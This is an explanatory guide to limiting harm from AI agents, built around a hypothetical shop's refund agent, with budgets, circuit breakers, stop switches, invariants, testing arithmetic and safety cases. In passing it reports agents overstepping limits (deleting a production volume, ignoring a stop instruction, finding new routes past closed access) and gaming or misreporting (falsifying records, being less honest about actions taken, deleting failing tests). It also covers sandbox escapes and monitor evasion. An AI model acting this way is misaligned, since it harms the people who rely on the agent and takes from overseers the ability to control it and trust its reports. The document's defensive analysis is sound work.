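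Backups are necessary when deletion is immediate or when staff notice damage late. The agent must not be able to delete them, even with every credential it can find. The shop could keep them in a separate account and let the backup program add copies but not remove or overwrite them. PocketOS's recent backups failed this requirement because they were in the volume that the agent deleted.

Live copies in several places do not replace backups, because a system that keeps the copies identical also copies deletions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund whose data Google Cloud deleted despite copies in different regions. The fund recovered its data from a backup with another company.

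A backup also restores only the data that existed when it was made. After a disruption to its research-sharing service, the Center for Open Science restored its database but permanently lost 7.5 hours of users' changes. Without Railway's disaster backups, PocketOS would have lost three months of changes. The shop should back up its refund and order records often enough that it could rebuild the missing period from other sources, such as the payment service's records.

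In both incidents, the people who needed to recover did not know they had a working way to do it. They would have found out from a restoration drill. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends testing recovery and judging the result partly by whether the restored data is intact. The drill should also establish who can start a restoration at the weekend and how long it takes.

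### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a change goes to a small group first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first group the canary and compares it with a control group that keeps the old version. For an agent, the change may be a new model, a new tool, or a few words in its instructions. According to Clinton, Anthropic does this by default with agents, enabling them for a small group and watching them before expanding access.

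If the shop sent only 100 of its 2,000 daily tickets to an upgraded refund agent, the new model could automatically pay out at most $20,000 a day instead of $400,000. The older model would handle the other tickets, and staff could compare the two models' refund rates, average payments and complaints.

A small group often misses rare failures. If the new model mishandles one ticket in 1,000, the shop has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure among the first 100 tickets, and about a 50 per cent chance after a week. The comparison also misses faults that both versions share. An attacker may wait until the rollout is complete, and some problems appear only when many agents run at once, such as when they compete for the same service. The shop therefore needs limits that stay in place after the rollout.

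### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit caps the total value of an agent's actions over a period, and a rate limit caps their number. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) places both in a series of nested limits, outside the sandbox and network restrictions, partly because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. The refund agent's $200 payments are an example.

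Suppose 100 tickets a day lead to legitimate automatic refunds averaging $60 each, or $6,000 in total. A daily budget of $20,000 is more than three times that amount and cuts the maximum automatic loss by a factor of 20. Once the budget runs out, further refunds wait for an employee.

If the spending counter resets at midnight, a faulty agent could spend $20,000 just before and another $20,000 just after, so the shop should count spending over the previous 24 hours. The policy decision point must also reserve the money before it approves a payment. Otherwise, ten sessions could each get approval to spend the same remaining $200 and together spend $2,000.

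An attacker can block service by using up a shared budget. If they obtain 100 refunds of $200, the budget is gone and Maria has to wait for her $40. A smaller limit for each customer, covering all their tickets, makes this harder. A generous budget also allows slow theft, because fraudulent refunds of $14,000 a day, on top of the normal $6,000, would never exceed the shared budget.

### Response time and the 67-day average

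For harm that accumulates, the loss is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time until it stops. With no daily budget, a refund agent that paid $200 on every ticket would lose money at this rate:

| Time until the agent stops | Loss |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $1,400 |
| 1 hour | $16,700 |
| 1 day | $400,000 |
| 7.5 days or more | $3 million, the whole account |

The $20,000 budget would stop these payments after about 72 minutes, even if nobody noticed them. A person who responded within five minutes would stop them sooner, but the shop can't count on such a fast response at three in the morning.

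The 67-day average that Clinton cites for containing insider incidents comes from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. The average had fallen from 81 days, but organisations contained only 13 per cent of incidents in less than 30 days. Over 67 days, the thief who takes $14,000 a day to stay within the shop's budget would get $938,000.

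*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) reports average costs of $14.2 million when containment takes less than 30 days and $21.9 million when it takes more than 90. Faster containment probably explains part of the difference, but serious incidents may also take longer to contain. These figures are a warning about existing procedures, not a forecast for agents. Employee carelessness caused 53 per cent of the incidents, and many of those probably did not get worse each day. DTEX, which sponsored the study, sells products for managing insider risk.

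Clinton's conclusion that companies must respond to agents in minutes is sound for a stream of bad refunds. But a response within minutes would not have helped PocketOS, where all the damage happened in nine seconds. When a single action can cause all the harm, the company has to prevent it, delay it or be able to reverse it.

Repairing the model is usually too slow to be the first response. In Google's podcast *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, a member of the Gemini safety team compares three kinds of repair. Engineers can block the exact wording of an attack very quickly, but a small rewording gets around the block. Newer methods that retrain only specific parts of the model take a couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy. Fixing a particular problem with even a small extra round of post-training, the stage after a model's main training, takes weeks. At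 the rate in the table, a four-hour repair would cost the shop about $67,000, so it should stop the refunds before repairing the model.

### Circuit breakers and the cost of false alarms

A circuit breaker halts the agent when some measurement passes a threshold, so it can react to an unusual pattern much earlier than a budget, which lets the agent continue until the money runs out. For example, if the shop's automatic refunds normally average $60, twenty refunds in a row of nearly $200 are suspicious even though they total only about $4,000.

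The shop has to choose how sensitive the breaker should be. Sales, holidays and a badly packed delivery can cause a burst of legitimate refunds. Assume hourly refunds exceed $1,000 in 1 per cent of normal hours and $4,000 in 0.1 per cent. A false alarm costs $100 in staff time and delayed service. The shop has two bad episodes a year, and each would use up the $20,000 budget if nothing stopped it sooner.

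| Breaker | False alarms a year | Cost of false alarms | Loss from bad episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips at $1,000 an hour | 88 | $8,800 | $2,000 | $10,800 |
| Trips at $4,000 an hour | 9 | $900 | $8,000 | $8,900 |
| None, daily budget only | 0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Either breaker is much better than none. The less sensitive one is slightly cheaper, but the sensitive one would be cheaper with three bad episodes a year. The shop doesn't know how many episodes to expect, so it should start with a rough threshold and adjust it as it learns how often the breaker trips and why.

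The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who receive them. With the sensitive breaker, only about one alarm in 45 would be real, and an employee who has restarted the agent after 40 false alarms may restart it again without checking. The shop can require whoever restarts it to examine a few recent refunds first. Similarly, under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

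An automatic stop is most attractive when stopping does little harm. Pausing refunds annoys customers, but pausing an agent that assigns ambulances could kill someone, so that system would need a safe way to continue without the agent. A sudden stop can also leave work half done. For example, an agent might cancel Maria's order for a replacement lamp and stop before placing the corrected one. Software engineers handle this by giving each step a matching action that undoes it, so that software can reverse the completed steps without the agent's help. This approach is called the saga pattern, and Huang and Zhou recommend it for agents that carry out plans.

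The breaker must take its measurements from the payment service, not from the agent's description of its work. Otherwise, an agent that mistakes larger refunds for $20 refunds would report $20 refunds to the breaker. Attackers can also trip a breaker to take the service down, and harm that builds up slowly may never trip it.

### Action logs and stop switches

Staff need an action log to find harm that the automatic limits miss, and to work out what to reverse. Clinton describes the records that Claude Cowork can send to a company's security monitoring system, which include each tool's name, the details of the call, whether it succeeded, how long it took, the user's identity and the session. For the refund agent, the log should also include the order number, the policy decision and the payment reference, which staff need in order to cancel the right payment. For an edit to a customer record,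 it should include the old value.

The gateway should write the log where the agent cannot change it, since METR found agents falsifying records in the Hugging Face case. Even a complete log is of little use if nobody reads it or if no alert flags the important entries. It can also create a privacy risk. Cowork's records include users' prompts by default, so a company may end up copying customers' private information into its monitoring system.

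A stop switch lets a person suspend an agent immediately. Clinton describes one for Cowork that disables every user's connections to other services at once, including those in active sessions. Administrators can also remove access from one group, or block changes through one connection while leaving the rest available. These narrower options matter because people may hesitate to use a switch that stops everyone's work. The shop could suspend payments while letting the agent keep answering questions about deliveries.

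The switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. An agent can ignore an instruction to stop, as the one deleting a researcher's email did. The switch must also cover every route to the outside world. Disconnecting Cursor from its approved tools would not have cancelled the Railway token in PocketOS's files, so anything else that held the token could still have used it. A switch also may not cancel payments already waiting in another system.

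The shop can test all this with an agent that issues one-cent refunds to a test account. An employee presses the switch, and the payment service's records show how many refunds went through afterwards. At least one test should take place at night with whichever employee is on duty, because the switch won't help if only the manager is allowed to use it.

### Holding refunds for 24 hours

The daily budget limits the refund agent's loss to $20,000 a day, but that money could still leave the account before anyone checks. The shop can reduce this loss by having the payment service accept each refund but wait 24 hours before sending the money, so that staff have time to cancel it. If their morning review catches nine out of ten bad refunds, the loss on the worst day falls from $20,000 to $2,000. The delay also means that Maria's $40 refund arrives a day later.

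The hold has the same weakness as Railway's 48-hour window. A refund issued just after Monday's review will appear in Tuesday's review with only minutes left to cancel it, and one issued on Friday afternoon will go out on Saturday if nobody works that day. The hold should therefore exceed the longest gap between reviews by enough time for staff to act. With a review every morning, a 30-hour hold would leave them at least six hours. If nobody works at weekends, refunds issued after Friday's review would need a 78-hour hold to leave the same margin on Monday.

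Holding the payment works because the shop still has the money. Delaying outgoing email by ten minutes can also help, since a breaker might detect an unusual burst of messages and cancel them before they are sent. But once a message reaches a stranger, the shop has no reliable way to get it back. It can change a leaked password and warn the affected customers, but the stranger still has their addresses and order histories.

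The shop therefore has to protect private data with limits that apply before a leak. The agent needs to open about 2,000 customer records a day, one for each ticket. A daily limit of 2,500 would leave some room for busy days. If a flaw in the gateway let the agent open any record, copying all 500,000 would then take 200 days instead of 17 minutes. That would give staff time to notice, but it wouldn't help the customers whose records leaked on the first day.

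## Judging whether a deployment is safe enough

The shop's refund agent now has a $200 limit on each ticket, a $20,000 daily budget and a delay before payments leave the account. Somebody still has to decide whether to switch it on. Before agreeing, a reviewer should ask for four things:

1. a short list of properties that must hold whatever the model does;
2. the results of tests that tried to break them;
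3. evidence about how the model behaves within its limits;
4. the name of a person who accepts the remaining risk.

Clinton writes that only people with the authority to accept a risk can deliberately accept it. At the shop this could be the finance director, who would have to explain the lost money, but not the developer, who built the agent and wants to see it running. The director should sign off on a stated loss, for one model version and one set of permissions.

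### Properties that must always hold

Engineers call a property that must hold at all times an invariant. "The agent handles refunds responsibly" does not qualify, because no program can check it. The shop could use these:

- Automatic refunds on one ticket never exceed $200.
- Refunds on one order never exceed what the customer paid for it.
- Automatic refunds never exceed $20,000 in any 24 hours.
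- A session never opens the record of anyone except the customer on its ticket.
- No refund starts more than ten seconds after an employee presses the stop switch.

A test program can check these without the model. It generates thousands of sequences of tool calls, sends them straight to the gateway and compares the payment service's records with the list. The sequences should include awkward cases, such as two sessions paying at the same moment or the harness repeating a refund after a network fault.

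The second invariant exposes a mistake in the shop's earlier policy. The policy limits each refund to the price and each ticket's total to $200, but it never adds up the refunds on one order. The agent could refund Maria's $40 lamp five times and pass every check. A person reading the policy could easily miss this, and proving that the gateway follows the policy wouldn't reveal it, but a program that tries repeated refunds would find it almost at once. The shop can fix the mistake by comparing the price with the total refunded on the order.

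Other tests have to be run with the model. In a commentary for SC Media, Karliner recommends testing how the agent responds when something blocks its task, when a tool fails and when it reads untrusted text meant to redirect it. Testers should confirm that the controls stop attempted violations. If the agent never attempts one, the test provides no evidence about the controls.

OpenAI tests its research systems in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. A successful attempt proves that the boundary has a gap, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the boundary is secure, because a better model might have succeeded.

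### Impossible or only tedious

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a blog essay about Anthropic's zero-trust guidance, quotes a question to ask of any control: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) gives the reasoning behind it. Rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message work largely by making an attack tedious, and a model can keep working through tedious steps. Anthropic prefers controls that hold even against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to a physical device, tokens that expire and the absence of a network path.

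The essay's objection is that repeated attempts cost money, because attackers have to pay for the text their models process. Suppose each attempt to trick the refund agent costs a dishonest customer 10 cents and works 0.2 per cent of the time. A success then costs $50 on average and brings in a $200 refund. If the shop could raise the cost of an attempt to $1, a success would cost $500 and the attack would lose money. The same attack would still be very profitable against an agent that could empty a $3 million account. Making attempts more expensive can therefore be worthwhile where other limits already keep the attacker's potential gain small.

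The answer also depends on which attack the reviewer is considering. The $20,000 budget is meant to prevent a $3 million loss in one day, but it doesn't stop a thief who takes $14,000 a day.

No software control can make a forbidden action strictly impossible. Strands Box, a sandbox for AI agents released by Amazon's cloud business AWS, sends an agent's commands, code, tool calls and network traffic through a policy engine, which can enforce rules such as a $100 daily cap on payments. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) quotes Marc Brooker of AWS, who acknowledges that this design depends on more trusted code, including complex interpreters, and that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". The policy engine also has gaps by design. If a user grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces that grant, but the agent's reads and changes to the file don't pass through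 the policy engine.

A reviewer should therefore ask which parts of the system have to work for the attack to be impossible. For the $200 limit, these include the gateway, the decision point, the order database and the network rule that blocks any other route from the agent to the payment service.

A graded scale gives a reviewer more information than a yes or no. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a commentary by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a draft taxonomy of sandboxes that scores enforcement from 0 to 4. A control scores 1 if the agent can ignore it, 2 if it is enforced by software that an operator could reconfigure, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is structural. A refund limit written in the agent's instructions would score 1, while the gateway's limit would score 2. A reviewer who sees the gateway's score knows to ask who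 can change its settings.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

A run of n tests without a failure only shows that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one bad run in 10,000, the shop would therefore need 30,000 clean tests, or about 15 days of its email. For one in 10 million, it would need 30 million tests, or 41 years of email. The shop cannot establish the lower rate by itself, and a supplier that claims it should explain how it knows.

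Even a large set of tests can miss the conditions that cause failures. During limited internal use of a model OpenAI had trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A staged rollout gives the shop a chance to find failures its tests missed while only a few tickets are at risk.

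### The refund agent with and without limits

The shop's agent reads 730,000 emails a year. Suppose a bad run without limits empties the $3 million account, and a bad run under the new policy costs $200. If p is the chance that any one email causes a bad run, the expected annual losses are

**without limits: $3,000,000 × (1 − (1 − p)^730,000)**

**with the $200 limit: $200 × 730,000 × p**

Without limits, the expected loss is the whole account multiplied by the chance of at least one bad run in the year. With the limit, it is $200 for every bad run the shop should expect. Two illustrative failure rates give these results:

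| Rate of bad runs | Expected number a year | Loss without limits | Loss with the $200 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 73 | $3 million, almost certainly | $14,600 |
| One in 10 million | 0.073 | $211,000 | $15 |

At the lower rate, the chance of any bad run in a year is about 7 per cent. Without the limit, making the model a thousand times more reliable reduces the expected loss only 14-fold, because a single failure is enough to empty the account. With the limit, the same improvement reduces the expected loss a thousandfold. In dollars, however, whichever safeguard the shop adds second saves much less than it would have saved alone.

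The calculation depends on four assumptions: every email has the same chance of causing a bad run, one failure does not make another more likely, nobody refills the account, and the $200 limit always works. The figures count only refunds, so they omit the cost of leaked customer records.

Suppose instead that one bad run in 1,000 gets past the limit and empties the account. With 73 bad runs a year, the chance of losing everything is again about 7 per cent, and the expected loss rises from $14,600 to about $226,000. With the more reliable model, the expected loss rises from $15 to about $234. The rare flaw in the limit would account for most of the expected loss in both cases, but the amount would be much smaller with the more reliable model.

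The assumption that failures are independent is the easiest to break. A model update affects every email at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an update that makes the agent pay $200 on every ticket, and staff take a day to stop it, the expected loss from updates alone is

**0.01 × 2,000 × $200 = $4,000 a year**

This is more than 270 times the $15 in the table, even though the $200 limit never fails. The daily budget would cut this amount to $200. No amount of testing on the old model would reveal the problem, so the director should not accept a $15 estimate that treats each email as independent.

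### Failures with a shared cause

The same mistake is easy to make when adding up layers of protection. Suppose two safeguards each fail to stop 1 per cent of bad requests. If they fail independently, a request gets past both of them once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. If p is the failure rate of each safeguard and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

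**P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

The chance that both safeguards fail is the chance of a shared-cause failure plus the chance that each fails independently. With p at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925. The pair is almost eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent.

If the shared cause also defeats a third safeguard, adding that safeguard improves the combined failure rate only from one in 925 to about one in 999. Halving the share of common failures improves the original pair's rate to about one in 1,700. The shop should therefore look for shared causes before it adds another layer. For example, its refund limit and circuit breaker might both fail if one administrator's password controls them, or if both convert a foreign currency with the same wrong exchange rate.

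Failures of alignment and of access limits are probably close to independent when the model makes an honest error, since misreading a price does not make the gateway easier to bypass. They are not independent when a capable model looks for gaps, because its misbehaviour then includes attempts to get past the limits. Suppose the model misbehaves on 1 per cent of tasks, and any one route past the limits has a 1 per cent chance of working. If the model tries 50 different routes when it misbehaves, and their chances are independent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of getting through. The joint failure rate is then about one in 250, compared with one in 10,000 if it tried a single route.

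Only new routes count, because ordinary code refuses an identical request every time. OpenAI's agents found such a route to Hugging Face after staff closed the earlier ones, and a leaky training environment can make a model more likely to look for one. Even so, one in 250 is better than the one in 100 the shop would get from the model's behaviour alone, so using both kinds of safeguard makes sense. But a reviewer should not multiply their failure rates together.

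OpenAI now changes how much it relies on each safeguard as a model moves towards release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and gives frontier models no live internet access. A model needs more access when it enters wider use, so OpenAI then has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls. This is reasonable if the evidence about alignment has improved by then.

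### Safety cases

A safety case puts such evidence into a single argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. The developer must explain why good test results support the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe, not just present them.

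In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety assurance begins when the designer draws a boundary around the system and states the conditions in which it will operate, and continues until the system goes out of use. If the boundary is too small, nobody will be responsible for some risks, and if it is too large, the designer will have to answer for things nobody at the company controls. Long adds that safety assurance usually concentrates on intended use, which would leave a serious gap for an agent that reads email from strangers. He also doubts that engineers know how to apply these methods to highly capable AI.

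A safety case can combine alignment with limits. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of dangerous systems could argue either that effective safeguards are in place or that the system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) connects the two kinds of argument. Its developer would have to defend four claims:

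1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which AI systems argue about the answer to a question.
2. At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a stated fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will not drift above a stated limit during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The shop has no debate game, but it can adapt the other three claims. It could argue from 30,000 tests without a bad run that bad runs occur less than once in 10,000 emails. It could then argue that the rate will stay that low because it has fixed the model version and compares refunds with the normal pattern. Finally, it could argue that 73 bad runs a year cost $14,600, which the director accepts. The claim that the rate will stay low needs the most scrutiny, since a new kind of attack could raise it even if the shop changes nothing.

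On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the measures under three headings:

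- **Alignment training.** Developers check training tasks with both AI agents and people, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to evade the monitors that read it.
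- **Containment.** Developers use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could touch. They keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions and aims to miss very few of them. A serious alert contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the run.

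These measures respond closely to what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident. They also treat the three safeguards as connected, for example by preventing graders from seeing the reasoning that monitors need. The blog commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says the proposal may not be sufficient but would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. None of this shows whether the shop's own gateway works, because a developer's safety case covers the model and the developer's systems. The shop has to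 supply the part about its permissions, data and staff.

### Evidence that expires

A safety case describes a particular system, and an agent can become a different system overnight. Karliner recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever the model, tools, integrations or permissions materially change. The shop can decide which tests are relevant by asking what each piece of evidence depended on:

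| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Failure rates, injection tests, attacks on the sandbox by the old model, alarm thresholds | Checks of the refund rules, restoration drills |
| New tool or connection | The inventory of what the agent can reach, data-flow labels, tests of tool combinations | Checks of unchanged rules for other tools |
| Wider permissions | The worst-case loss, invariants that depended on the old limits, the director's acceptance | Tests of the kernel and network boundary, if access to them is unchanged |
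| Fault found in a past test | Every result from the faulty configuration | Results from other configurations |

A newer model may also behave worse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it had regressed from GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more inclined to push ahead without asking for permission. Both regressions would matter greatly to a shop that relied on the agent to report its actions accurately or to ask before acting.

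A faulty test environment can invalidate evidence months later. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one problem in one test scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to ask whether its tests used an affected configuration. Testers can answer only if they recorded which version ran, how they configured it, who approved it and what changed afterwards.

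Some evidence of safety goes out of date even if the shop changes nothing. A sandbox that passed its tests in March may have a publicly known flaw in April. Anthropic warns that AI models are good at turning a published software fix into an attack on systems that have not installed it, and recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an attack becoming available. Risk registers, the lists in which companies record accepted risks, also go out of date. Clinton argues that quarterly reviews by staff cannot keep up with agents that change every few weeks, and recommends automating some of the review.

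### When more protection costs more than it saves

OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing cost of the models it covered, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Stricter security for research systems also caused significant costs and delays. If the shop spent 5 cents on the model for each email, monitoring that added 20 per cent would cost $7,300 a year. If one run in 10,000 went wrong and each bad run lost the $200 limit, the shop would lose $14,600 a year, and the monitor would have to prevent half of that loss to pay for itself. If only one run in 10 million went wrong, the monitor could never pay for itself by catching individual refunds, and the daily budget is a cheaper defence against a bad update.

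Lost usefulness can cost much more. Suppose a stricter policy wrongly refuses 5 per cent of tickets, and handling each one takes an employee six minutes, adding ten hours of work a day. At $30 an hour, the shop would spend about $110,000 a year to prevent a loss of at most $14,600. The same policy might be worthwhile if it also protected the customer records, because a leak could cost $5 million and could not be undone. A reviewer therefore needs figures for both wrongful refusals and prevented attacks.

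Refusing the agent also carries risk. Clinton warns that employees who cannot get an agent approved may connect one anyway, usually with no monitoring and no off switch. Clinton's employer sells agents and benefits from approvals, but the arithmetic can support the warning. At a rate of one in 10,000, an unofficial agent that read a tenth of the shop's email would have about seven bad runs a year. If it held the finance department's credentials, it would almost certainly empty the account. Even a 1 per cent chance that somebody installs such an agent would mean an expected loss of $30,000, about twice that of the approved agent.

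At Anthropic, compliance staff who were not engineers built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see the agents. Clinton advises reviewers to look for the conditions under which they would approve a proposal. For the refund agent, those conditions might be a corrected rule on repeated refunds, a successful test of the stop switch and a month limited to 100 tickets a day.

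### Controls for three agents

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) groups controls into three tiers by an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance. The minimum controls should depend on the possible damage, because an inexperienced company can lose its entire database just as an experienced one can.

Suppose the shop wants two more agents besides the refund agent, one that summarises internal reports for one manager and another that writes code for its website. The summariser can only read a chosen folder and display text. The coding agent works on a copy of the website's code and proposes changes to the live version.

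| | Read-only summariser | Refund agent | Coding agent near production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | A misleading summary, or confidential text shown to the wrong person | Bad refunds and leaked customer records | A deleted database, stolen credentials or a hidden flaw in live code |
| Access | One folder, with the manager's own reading rights | One customer and $200 a ticket | The project's code and test data, with no production credentials |
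| Untrusted text | Plain-text output, so that links and images cannot send data out | A fixed set of complaint categories and registered email addresses | Outside code and web pages treated as hostile |
| Isolation | No network access for the agent's tools | No route to payments except the gateway | A temporary virtual machine with a short list of destinations |
| Human decision | The manager checks important claims against the report | An employee approves refunds above $200 | A reviewer approves every change before release |
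| Recovery | Correct the summary | Daily budget, delayed payments and a stop switch | Staged release, delayed deletion and backups in another account |
| Testing | Accuracy and access rights | Invariants, injection attempts and a small rollout | All of these, plus attempts by a strong model to escape |
| Who accepts the risk | The manager | The finance director | The head of engineering, with a security reviewer |

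The summariser needs few security controls because it can do little directly. But if the manager will close a warehouse based on its summary, most of the remaining risk is that the summary is wrong, and a stronger sandbox would not reduce that risk.

The coding agent needs the most protection, partly because other programs act on what it writes. Karliner's company presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, in which trusted software outside the sandbox acted on what a restricted agent produced. The shop should therefore test what its build system and developers' editors do with the agent's files. A policy engine that tracks earlier actions, such as the one in Strands Box, can also block the agent from submitting code until the tests have passed. The shop must then keep the agent from editing those tests, because the agent could otherwise satisfy the rule by deleting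 the ones that fail.
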